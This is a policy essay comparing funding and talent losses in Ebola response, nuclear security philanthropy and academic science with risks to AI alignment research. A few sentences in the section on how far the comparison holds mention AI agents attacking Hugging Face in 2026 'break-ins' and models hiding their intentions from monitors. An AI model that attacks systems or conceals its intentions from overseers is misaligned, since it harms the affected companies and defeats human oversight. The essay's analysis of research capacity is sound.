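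The much larger outbreak in Congo came from Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. The outbreak began in Ituri, a remote north-eastern province affected by armed conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January or February | First human infections, judging by the virus's genes |
| 9 April | A test on a suspected patient finds nothing |
| 24 April | First documented patient develops symptoms |
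| 5 May | WHO learns of an unusual cluster of deaths |
| 14 May | A laboratory in Kinshasa finds an Ebola virus in 8 of 13 samples |
| 15 May | Congo declares an outbreak and Uganda confirms its first case |
| 17 May | WHO declares an international emergency |

The first row is the least certain. It comes from a *Nature Medicine* study of 21 usable virus genomes, described in ERR's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*. The researchers said this was too few to fix a date. They inferred months of hidden spread from the number of mutations, several of which had the pattern that a human enzyme leaves.

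Mirugwe, a public health researcher in Uganda, compares the delay with earlier outbreaks in WHO's African region. Between 2017 and 2019, half of them were detected within 8 days, and the middle half took 2 to 28 days. He considers the 2026 delay well outside that range, but this depends on the starting date. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, date the first documented symptoms to 24 April, 20 days before the laboratory result, which is slow but within the range. Counted from January, the delay is about four months, far outside it. The older figures presumably start with the first case investigators could trace, so 20 days may be the fairer comparison.

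Several causes of delay had nothing to do with American money. The rapid tests in use were for other Ebola species. Bleeding, the symptom that makes doctors suspect Ebola, occurred in only 5 to 10% of confirmed cases, according to WAM's *WHO warns of high child death rate in DR Congo Ebola outbreak* (2026), and the early patients seemed to have malaria or typhoid. Scientists had known the virus for nearly two decades and had tests for it, but no system for getting the tests where they were needed (Nuzzo, *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, 2026), a gap that existed while USAID was still open.

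The best evidence against the cuts concerns the transport of samples. Testing started in late April, but the samples had to travel more than 600 miles to Kinshasa. Some arrived late and others had degraded because they were poorly packed, according to WXXI News' *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026). USAID used to train health workers to pack such samples and helped to ship them. Ana Budipo-Mbuyamba, the agency's former health director in Congo, recalled using USAID money to get a plane for samples from remote parts of Ituri. WHO also blamed cancelled flights, and a donor with its own budget for planes might have found another way to move the samples.

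American officials learned of the outbreak only on 14 May, nine days after WHO, which the United States had left. A State Department official told reporters that no USAID person or programme in the region would have detected the virus, and that Ebola programmes had carried over to the department. *US funding cuts have hampered response to the deadly Ebola crisis* (Kent and Hansler, 2026) also reports the view of the International Rescue Committee, an aid group working in Congo, that cuts had contributed to late detection. Both could be right, because an agency can have nobody looking for Ebola in a district and still pay for the vehicles, gloves and training that the local nurses depend on.

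The size of the cuts is less disputed than their effect. American aid to Congo fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $451 million in 2025, according to an advocacy group quoted in Semafor's *Ebola outbreak prompts scrutiny of Trump cuts* (2026). The Republican chairman of the House health committee blamed the slow response on fighting and difficult terrain, while the committee's senior Democrat saw "a straight line" from the cuts to the outbreak. The Democrat's claim is too strong, because an animal probably infected the first patient and no aid programme could have ruled that out.

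In *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the spread from case records and mobile phone data. Zon.it's *Come è iniziata l'epidemia di Ebola in Congo* reports that they attribute the failure of surveillance to the unfamiliar species and to the loss of funding for community health programmes after the USAID cuts. But Mirugwe knows of no published data on which laboratory contracts or field jobs in eastern Congo ended, or on how well the same districts detected disease before and after the cuts. Without such data, nobody can say how many days the cuts delayed detection. Even a few days would matter, because Ebengo and colleagues estimate that the outbreak initially doubled about every ten days.

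Uganda is the closest thing to a control group, because it had the same virus and its American aid had also fallen steeply. It confirmed its first case on the day Congo declared the outbreak. According to *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness*, it ended with 20 cases, when Congo had thousands. But Uganda is at peace, most of its patients had come from Congo, and its doctors knew what to look for almost from the start. It also had 100 CDC staff in May, compared with nearly 30 in Congo. The contrast suggests that cuts do the most harm where the health system is already weak, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the cuts from those of the weak system.

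### What came back, and how quickly

By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In the first six months, responders increased the number of laboratories that could test for the virus from two to more than two dozen, opened close to 2,000 treatment beds and trained over 17,000 community health workers, according to a joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). WHO and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, led the response with nearly 100 partner organisations. CEPI had vaccine designs that scientists could adapt because it had funded research on the wider Ebola family before the outbreak, according to its *Bundibugyo Virus*.

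Equipment and basic training came back within months, but early detection of infections did not. In November only 15% of new patients were contacts that health workers already knew about, according to Reuters' *Congo's Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak*. Contact tracing depends on people naming everyone they have met, often to a stranger, in a place where armed groups have attacked health workers. A surge of money can't quickly create that trust, though conflict would have made it scarce even if the old programmes had continued.

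The Ebola response plan for the six months to May 2027 needs $1.576 billion, according to Yeni Safak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*. By comparison, USAID's STRIDES programme, which built up disease detection in partner countries, was an investment of about $245 million. The charity Oxfam reports in *Aid cuts, neglected infrastructure worsened Congo Ebola outbreak, Oxfam says* (2026) that much of the water and sanitation infrastructure donors had built during the previous epidemic had fallen into disrepair. Restoring essential services took two months, in which nearly 800 people died, though Oxfam doesn't show how many of them clean water would have saved.

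### How far the comparison with alignment holds

Pandemic preparedness can lose far more people than work in alignment. The CDC cuts of April 2025 covered about four times as many jobs as there are technical AI safety researchers in McAleese's count. But in both fields, a single problem can have only a few experts. In 2017, only a handful of laboratories knew how to hold a coronavirus spike protein in its folded shape, and only a handful of researchers now work on steganography or agent foundations.

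Funding was also once similar, with the NIH spending about $40 million a year on coronaviruses before 2020 and Open Philanthropy spending $46 million on AI safety in 2023. But coronavirus research had more funders to fall back on, while AI safety gets most of its philanthropic money from one donor. *Consolidation in a crisis* looked at which funders scientists acknowledged in coronavirus papers before Covid-19. The NIH came first with 16.9% of the funded papers, followed by two Chinese government agencies with 14.3% and 10.7%.

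A larger difference is who keeps working when the specialists leave. Hospitals treat Ebola patients even if nobody has funded surveillance, so an outbreak eventually becomes visible. Vaccine makers still have products to sell, and most countries still have a health ministry. AI has some equivalents. Companies fix faults that annoy customers, and Hugging Face itself detected and disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. But no equivalent of sick patients would reveal a model that was hiding its intentions. Only the lab's own monitoring staff and a few outside evaluators would be in a position to catch it, and their jobs and access were in dispute in 2026.

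SARS and MERS led coronavirus researchers to focus on one family of viruses and one protein, and McLellan's group could test its idea on a real pathogen. Alignment researchers have mostly had to build stand-ins, such as models they misalign on purpose. The break-ins of 2026 have given them real cases to study and may also bring in money, as SARS did. If funders behave as they did after SARS, the money will begin to shrink a few years after the last frightening incident, and the groups worth protecting will be those that still have something to work on at that point.

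Outbreaks also show the danger of preparing only for the last one. Congo's rapid tests could detect the usual Ebola species but missed a known relative. Nuzzo therefore wants tests that cover whole families of viruses, and CEPI funds vaccines on the same principle. An evaluation designed to detect the kinds of misconduct seen in last year's AI models could likewise miss a new kind, so keeping only the researchers who work on problems that have already occurred would be a mistake.

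The comparison fails in at least three places, one of which is how well old knowledge carries over. Coronavirus spikes are similar enough that a change found on MERS also worked on a virus that had not yet been discovered. AI companies, however, deliberately redesign their models. If they adopt models that no longer write out their reasoning, much of Korbak and Balesni's knowledge of how to read it would lose its value, whether or not they still had jobs. Some alignment methods, such as learning from human feedback, have survived redesigns.

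The two fields also differ in how much influence researchers have over the danger. An alignment researcher who resigns from a lab, as Leike did, loses a say in what the lab releases, while a virologist who resigns had no say in what the virus would do next. The nearest parallel in biology is the dispute over virus collecting, in which critics thought that the research could cause an outbreak and that stopping it would make people safer.

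The third is time. The Covid-19 vaccines arrived about a year into the pandemic and still saved millions of lives, and Congo's responders could build laboratories during the outbreak. Late help is useful when harm grows over months and people can see it. Most AI incidents so far have been like that, and companies have paused, investigated and repaired the faults. Researchers such as Hubinger fear a failure that leaves nobody able to make repairs, and then only work finished beforehand would help. How much of the loss could be made up later if researchers left alignment therefore depends heavily on which kind of failure one expects.

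## Nuclear security: the MacArthur Foundation's exit

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that had funded work on nuclear risks since the 1980s, decided at the end of 2020 to stop, and its last projects finished in 2024. The US government cut its pandemic work within months, but a private donor can leave a field slowly, with warnings and final grants. Unlike the FTX collapse, MacArthur's exit was planned, so it shows how much damage a careful withdrawal can prevent.

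### Who works on nuclear risk outside government

Most people who work on nuclear weapons work for governments or their contractors. The independent field consists of think tanks, university groups and non-profits that study arms control treaties, the risk of war, and the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Krepon divides the field into policy-minded academics, activists who work with the public or Congress, and "wonkish" groups such as the Stimson Center, where he worked.

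These groups mostly produce ideas and keep people talking. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2022) gives an example from the talks that led to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran's reactor at Arak could have made plutonium for weapons. A Princeton team, with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, suggested a new reactor core that could not make weapons-grade material. Iran then offered to cut its plutonium production sharply, which removed a technical obstacle to the deal. Donors also paid for back-channel talks between experts over dinners in Geneva.

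*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private funding for nuclear security work at about $47 million a year. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, just under a third. Toma, who ran an association of peace and security donors, compared the total with the $63.4 billion a year the US government spends on its nuclear forces.

The money would not employ many people. The Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff and a budget of $1.6 million in 2021, according to its *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. At the same cost per head, $47 million would employ about 340 people, a little over half of McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers. This estimate is rough because universities pay many of the academics and the association may not be typical.

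According to a MacArthur analysis cited in the *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), at least 17 donors gave $1 million or more a year to nuclear work between 2015 and 2018. MacArthur was the largest donor from 2016. Krepon names the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund as the other two that made large commitments year after year.

Other estimates of MacArthur's share are higher. The foundation put it at about 45%, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy gives nearly 60% for 2021. A single year's figure can jump when a donor awards several years of funding at once, and the main database relies on donors to report their own grants. Even at 60%, nuclear security would have depended less on MacArthur than AI safety did on Coefficient Giving in 2025.

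### A bet with a deadline

In 2015 MacArthur made its nuclear programme one of its "Big Bets", which were ambitious and time-limited. The programme aimed to get all countries to stop producing weapons-usable uranium and plutonium and to eliminate their stocks. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

MacArthur expected the grants to work in three steps. Grantees would first develop proposals, brief officials and keep experts from rival countries talking. By 2025, this would help stabilise the nuclear regime, meaning the treaties, rules and habits that restrain countries from building and using nuclear weapons. A stable regime would then allow governments to negotiate a global agreement on the materials by 2030.

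The foundation hired Gienapp's team at the evaluation firm ORS Impact to check whether this was happening. The team interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and donors, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear issues.

They found good evidence for the first step. Grantees had contributed to the closure of a South Carolina plutonium facility and to a decision to fund research on running American submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons. They had also helped Japan find options for its excess plutonium and Finland plan long-term storage. The grantees' proposals had reached congressional staff, but the grantees had trouble influencing President Trump's White House.

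The second step was failing. By 2020 the United States had pulled out of the Iran deal and two treaties with Russia, one on medium-range missiles and one that allowed observation flights. Formal negotiations had not begun on a proposed treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. The evaluators called much of the grantees' effect on the regime palliative, meaning it slowed a decline. They saw no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

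The MacArthur Foundation said in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it left nuclear security because it saw no way to reach its goals in the time it had allowed. Its president, John Palfrey, gave a more general reason in Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. He said that a foundation that never ends a programme can't change with the times or support a wider range of grantees.

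### The final grants

The foundation emailed its grantees in February 2021, according to Inside Philanthropy. It then spent a further $30 million on what it called a capstone. Its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* dates the last grant decisions to June 2022. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rates the four main parts on a scale of none, some, mixed and good.

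| Purpose | Grants | Recipients | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep core organisations going | $12.8M | 10 | Good |
| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some |

The core organisations could spend their money as they needed, which many of them valued. The research on deterrence, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents attacks, did less well, partly because two years was too short to produce much rigorous work.

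### What the grantees lost

The Arms Control Association had been getting $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget. In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) told supporters of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which he ran, that it would lose $335,000 a year. This was its largest grant and 28% of its roughly $1.2 million budget.

Both organisations survived. In 2024 Tierney told Inside Philanthropy that the center was "very stable", and in November 2026 it was still publishing regularly and training interns. But these two had other donors. Toma's map of the field shows a group of organisations that had few major funders besides MacArthur, and those were the most likely to close.

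Nearly half of the ten core organisations had found some replacement money by 2024. Most still worried whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis. These were some of the best-known groups in the field, and they had three years to prepare.

Less is known about the people who left. In 2022 Toma predicted, with "very high confidence", a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. The summary of the 2024 evaluation doesn't name any organisation that closed or give the number of people who left, so it neither confirms nor refutes her forecast. A few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

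If that is right, the exit partly undid the final grants, which had provided $5.5 million to bring such people in. The loss would also take years to show. The evaluators noted that the same people had led the field for decades. An organisation can keep publishing while its experienced staff remain, and discover only when they retire that nobody has learned their work.

### The war in Ukraine and the search for new donors

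Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when MacArthur still had final grants to award. Four days later, Young (2022) asked in *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?* why no donor from the effective altruism movement had replaced the foundation's money. (The NTI, or Nuclear Threat Initiative, is one of the field's largest non-profits.) MacArthur did not reverse its exit, and made its last grant decisions that June.

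By then one new donor, Longview Philanthropy, had come forward. It had made Carl Robichaud, a former nuclear grant-maker at the Carnegie Corporation, co-lead of the programme, and it expected to give about $10 million a year. Toma therefore expected a gap of only about $5 million a year once MacArthur's payments ended. But part of Longview's award from the FTX Future Fund was for nuclear grants, and the fund collapsed that November.

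Existing donors also helped. The Skoll Foundation said in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear grants. The Ploughshares Fund, whose chief executive, Emma Belcher, had run MacArthur's nuclear programme, offered other groups flexible funding and support services. These efforts don't seem to have replaced all of MacArthur's funding. MacArthur's evaluators wrote in 2024 that the field would have far fewer financial resources.

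The war in Ukraine made nuclear risk front-page news, but it doesn't seem to have attracted as much money as ChatGPT brought to AI safety. Public alarm doesn't reliably bring in funding, even when the danger is obvious.

Arms control weakened while the grants ran out. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Questions for Trump and Putin on Reducing Nuclear Dangers* had warned the previous summer that the two countries could not extend it again and had not begun talks on a successor. Inkstick's *Does Trump Really Care About Getting Rid of Nuclear Weapons* reports that Congress had also diverted money from nonproliferation programmes to weapons development.

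Independent experts were therefore losing their largest private donor as public money for prevention also came under pressure. The field could still respond to events. In November 2026, Tierney's former grantee organisation was commenting on the first summit between the United States, Russia and China. Without headcounts from before and after the foundation's exit, it is unclear how much less the field can do than in 2020.

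### Should MacArthur have changed its goal instead?

MacArthur had a serious case for leaving. It set a goal with a date, paid outsiders to check its progress and acted on what they found. Later events mostly supported its forecast, since the nuclear regime was weaker in 2025 than when the programme began. Money spent on a goal that grantees can't reach also can't be spent on other problems.

An opinion article in The Hill suggests that MacArthur may have lost faith in cautious, step-by-step arms control, and lists seven foundations, including Rockefeller, Ford and Hewlett, as having already done so. This is weak evidence, because foundations leave fields for many reasons. One of the seven, Skoll, was still making nuclear grants in 2024.

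Grantees replied that the deadline was unrealistic. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts had been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, so nobody should have expected a breakthrough within five or ten years. His association was also puzzled that the board had not moved the money to parts of its nuclear work that were succeeding.

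The evaluation gives this second point some support. Gienapp and colleagues meant their findings to improve the strategy, and they identified several opportunities, such as Japan's stated commitment to dispose of its plutonium and the need for rules on new types of reactor. They had also seen grantees influence decisions in individual countries. A funder could reasonably have responded to the report by concentrating on work of this kind. The evaluation justified dropping the global goal, but leaving the field altogether was a separate choice.

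Grantees also pointed to their record. Tierney noted that the world's nuclear arsenals had shrunk from more than 70,000 weapons to fewer than 15,000 since the Reagan administration. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Most of the reduction followed the end of the Cold War, which foundations did not cause. But Krepon argues that outside experts had worked out plans for deep cuts and securing Soviet weapons before political leaders took them up. If he is right, the field is valuable partly because it has plans ready when governments want them, as coronavirus laboratories did in 2020.

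### Judging work whose success is that nothing happens

Krepon's broader complaint is that donors measure success by what happens, while in this field what doesn't happen matters as much. He counts every year without a nuclear war as a success for the grants, but a year could also pass without one if the grants had achieved nothing.

The absence of nuclear war is almost no evidence of whether the independent experts' work is effective. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year without the experts and 0.9% with them. The chance of getting through six years without a war, about the length of MacArthur's bet, is then 94.1% without them and 94.7% with them. Over 75 years, it is 47% without them and 51% with them.

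The work could still be very cost-effective. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says that a nuclear exchange in 1983 would have killed up to 288 million people outright. Cutting the yearly risk of such a war by 0.1 percentage points would save 288,000 lives a year on average. At $47 million a year, each life saved would cost about $160. If the reduction were a thousand times smaller, each would cost about $160,000. Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

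A funder can judge the steps in between, as MacArthur's evaluators did, but this is also difficult. Toma points out that few politicians will admit that a campaign changed their minds about a treaty. Gienapp and colleagues found it hard to separate the effect of MacArthur's grants from everything else, and relied on comparing several kinds of evidence, including what grantees and officials told them.

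Work that only slows a decline is especially easy to undervalue. If a grant makes a treaty system deteriorate half as fast, it has done a lot of good, but the system is still getting worse. To credit the grant properly, a funder has to estimate how bad things would have been without it, and that estimate will depend heavily on whom the funder asks.

Some contributions are easier to trace. The Princeton team produced a reactor design, Iran responded to it, and the negotiators reached a deal. The US withdrawal from the deal in 2018 did not make the research bad. A funder could sensibly judge a group by whether officials used its work and whether somebody else would have supplied it in time. By that test, a funder reviewing MacArthur's grants would probably have kept funding the work on uranium and plutonium in individual countries, and scrutinized attempts to sway the White House more closely.

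Success is also hard to show in alignment research, since the greatest success would be a catastrophe that never happens. But alignment researchers can run experiments that nuclear experts can't, such as comparing models trained with and without a safety method. A funder can therefore judge much alignment work by its results, though a method that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

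Governance work in AI safety is closer to the nuclear case, because its results depend on what governments and companies decide. A donor who demands a binding treaty on AI within ten years could end up, as MacArthur did, with useful proposals and better-informed officials but no treaty.

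## What happened to other sciences when leading scientists were removed

Nobody has published a count of the nuclear experts who left their field after MacArthur did, so the size of that loss is mostly guesswork. Economists have measured similar losses more precisely in the life sciences and mathematics, where databases record who published what over decades. They looked for scientists who were lost for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research, because ordinary departures are hard to interpret. If a researcher resigns from a failing laboratory, its output will fall whether or not the resignation did any harm. Fatal heart attacks aren't concentrated in failing laboratories, so a fall in output after one is much more likely to result from the loss of the scientist.

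### Co-authors of scientists who died suddenly

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang identified about 10,000 eminent American life scientists, roughly 5% of the profession, by criteria such as large grants, highly cited papers and early prizes. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. The economists followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had coauthored a paper with one of the 112.

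They matched nearly every co-author with a similar scientist whose eminent co-author had survived, and compared how the two groups' output changed. For example, suppose the bereaved co-authors went from ten papers a year to eight, while the matched scientists went from ten to nine. The death would then have reduced the bereaved co-authors' output by one paper a year, since they would have lost the other paper anyway. The actual calculation gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

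After a star scientist died, their co-authors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline became statistically clear only three to four years after the death, and there was no sign of recovery. The effect is surprising because most co-authors had only loose ties to the star. The typical co-author had written a single paper with the star, and on average nine years had passed since their last joint paper.

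Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations. If stars had helped mainly by steering grants, co-authors should have lost more when the star sat on an NIH review panel, but they didn't. Co-authors at the star's own institution did no worse than those elsewhere. But co-authors whose topics were closest to the star's lost roughly a further 12%. Co-authors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more, though that result is less certain. The economists concluded that the stars had supplied ideas that nobody else did, but called their case circumstantial because they could not rule out that stars had influenced journal editors.

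The loss was greatest for co-authors early in their careers, and there was no clear loss for those more than 25 years past their degree. Former trainees of the star lost no more than other co-authors, but this is weak evidence that losing a mentor does little harm. The sample included only trainees who had become faculty members, and the economists excluded those who had held their degree for less than five years when the star died. Students who gave up science after losing their supervisor are therefore missing from the data.

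### Subfields that lost their leader

A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to the subjects that 452 eminent life scientists had worked on before they died. All of them died while still active, many after a long illness. The title refers to a saying based on the physicist Max Planck's view that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

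The economists defined subfields using the software that suggests related articles in PubMed, the main index of medical research. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, they treated the suggested articles as one subfield. One subfield, for instance, was based on a 1998 paper about how yeast forms spores, from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003. The 452 scientists had 3,076 such subfields, which contained an average of 76 papers when the star died. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields whose stars had lived.

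After a star scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so their decline reduced its output by about 2%, while the increase from everyone else added nearly 8%. Overall, output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero.

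These increases are relative to the comparison group. Most subfields were already shrinking by the time the star died, and those that lost a star shrank more slowly than the comparison group. The counts also leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show whether the newcomers made up for the papers the star would have written.

The newcomers' extra papers were unusually influential. The table sorts papers by non-collaborators according to how often other scientists went on to cite them.

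| Later citations, compared with all papers of the same year | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the growth came from papers that turned out to matter.

The additional papers came mostly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few of them were beginners. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but used more recent ideas from elsewhere, and the growth came from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work.

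Why these outsiders had stayed away is less clear. The stars are unlikely to have blocked them directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on an NIH grant panel and another three had edited journals. The economists think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Entry rose by 13% where the star was in the more cited half and by a statistically insignificant 4% where the star was in the less cited half. The rise also seemed smaller in close-knit subfields and where the star's collaborators had influence over grants. Many of these differences are too imprecise to be sure of.

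The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote less on their previous subjects. A death therefore seems to redirect research without increasing it. Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions, and they thought most stars had probably done society more good than harm.

In one study, co-authors lost 5 to 8% of their output overall. In the other, they lost about a fifth of their output in the star's own subfields. Although the samples differ, the two results together suggest that many co-authors partly moved to other topics, and outsiders took up some of the questions they left.

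### The dismissal of German scientists

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. Those expelled lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines how the expulsions affected doctoral students in mathematics.

Germany had 224 mathematicians with the right to lecture at a university at the start of 1933, and 41 of them had lost their posts by the end of 1934. These 41 were 18% of the total, but they had written 31% of the articles in leading journals over the previous eight years and received 47% of the citations. Their average age was 43, compared with 50 for the colleagues who stayed. Göttingen, one of the best departments in the world, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians. When the Nazi education minister asked how mathematics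 was doing there, David Hilbert told him that there was really none left.

Of the 33 German mathematics departments, 15 lost nobody in those two years. Waldinger could therefore compare students at departments that lost professors with students at departments that did not, before and after 1933. Nazi policies that affected all universities alike would not distort the comparison. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier articles, and followed the later careers of 690 people who received doctorates between 1923 and 1938.

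| Outcome for the student | Average for all 690 | Effect of a typical difference in faculty quality (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Wrote anything that others cited | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6 |

Waldinger estimated these effects for a rise in department quality, so a fall of the same size would do equal harm. If a department's quality fell by one standard deviation, a student with an average chance of becoming a full professor would lose about half of that chance. Times Higher Education reported that students of highly cited professors suffered most.

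Universities took years to fill most of the dismissed professors' posts, because few suitable candidates were free and the states did not want to pay a successor's salary while they were still paying the dismissed professor's pension. Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated soon after they lost their posts, so they could hardly go on supervising their old students.

Established scientists did much better than students. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) covers all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that the quality of a professor's local colleagues had no effect on the professor's own output, but the quality of his co-authors did. Professors who lost a brilliant co-author, even one in another city, often couldn't work as well. This agrees with the American finding that sharing a building with the star made no difference.

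The departments took far longer to recover. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of German universities during the Second World War. In the short run, losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by about 0.05. Bombed departments had caught up by the 1960s, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals.

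Individual professors hardly suffered from losing their colleagues, but their departments did badly for a long time because a department's output also depends on whom it hires next. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did especially lasting damage because stars attract other good scientists. A department that loses its best people hires weaker scientists, which makes it less attractive to the next candidates.

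### The arrival of Soviet mathematicians

Fields can also gain people suddenly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and over 300 settled in the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation from the West and had concentrated on different topics, such as partial differential equations, so some American specialties gained many newcomers and others almost none.

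American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the Soviets' published less after 1992. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. Papers by the Soviet mathematicians who immigrated made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total American output grew much. The likely reason is that the number of university posts and journal pages hardly changed, so more people competed for them.

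Borjas and Doran later found that American mathematicians had moved away from the topics where many Soviets worked. Nearly the opposite happened in the life sciences, where outsiders moved into a subfield after its star died. In both cases, researchers seem to have avoided topics where they would face strong competitors. Among mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union, Borjas and Doran found clear harm only to those whose best co-authors had emigrated.

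Arriving scientists don't always displace others. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found in 2014 that American inventors took out about 31% more patents in the fields of chemistry in which Jewish scientists expelled from Germany had worked. The increase came mainly from new inventors entering those fields, rather than from existing ones becoming more productive. Industrial chemistry may have had more room to grow than university mathematics. Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. For example, Richard Courant, whom the Nazis dismissed from Göttingen, later founded a leading mathematics institute at New York University.

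### Why some losses healed and others did not

The German students lost more than their professors did because they had fewer alternatives. A professor could get ideas by letter from a co-author in another city, while a student depended on whoever was teaching in his department that year. The American data show a similar but milder pattern, with older co-authors coping better with a star scientist's death.

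Subfields could reopen because scientists can start publishing on a new topic without being hired to work on it. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many of whom had the skills to move to a nearby topic. A university department, however, can replace a professor only if it has the money, finds a good candidate and persuades that person to come.

The size of the shock also mattered. The American stars died one at a time and left a functioning laboratory system behind, while Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians within two years. The studies also measured different parts of science, not the whole. A study of one subfield can show a recovery without counting the work that newcomers abandoned elsewhere, and a study of one department can show a permanent loss without counting the success of its former members abroad.

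The difference between losing people and losing buildings is probably the most useful result for anyone planning to protect a field. Governments could pay to rebuild laboratories, but money alone did not bring back the scientists or those who would have followed them. Alignment research lost money but kept its people in the FTX collapse, and it recovered much as bombed departments did.

### Which case alignment research resembles

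Some alignment research is as open to outsiders as yeast research. Anyone with the right training can work on agent foundations, and many interpretability methods need only an open-weight model and a modest budget. If Vanessa Kosoy stopped working on the learning-theoretic agenda, mathematicians from elsewhere could in principle take up its questions and bring new ideas. They might be more willing to do so once its founder had gone. Nobody has tested whether the presence of well-known alignment researchers discourages newcomers.

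But alignment has far fewer researchers in neighboring subfields who could replace those who leave. The life science entrants came from a workforce hundreds of times larger than the one McAleese counted, and the subfields they left could spare them. If a dozen researchers who study scheming resigned and their replacements came from other alignment teams, some other neglected problem would lose them. Replacements from the wider field of machine learning would be a gain for alignment, but they would take longer to become useful.

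The life sciences are a poor comparison for work inside frontier labs, because outsiders can't enter that work unless a company lets them in. Azoulay and colleagues warned that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it are likely to favour insiders as successors. They also left open whether their results apply to research in companies. But in one of their checks, subfields that relied on large clinical trials, which are also costly and tightly organised, changed by similar amounts to the rest, though there were too few of them to be sure. Frontier training runs are more exclusive than clinical trials, since no public agency gives out places on them. When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, no university group could take over its requests for computing power.

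After Olah's group left OpenAI, other researchers there eventually resumed interpretability work with a different method. This fits the pattern of fresh approaches after a leader leaves, and shows that they can sometimes come from insiders instead of newcomers. But it happened only because the company still had people and models to put on the problem.

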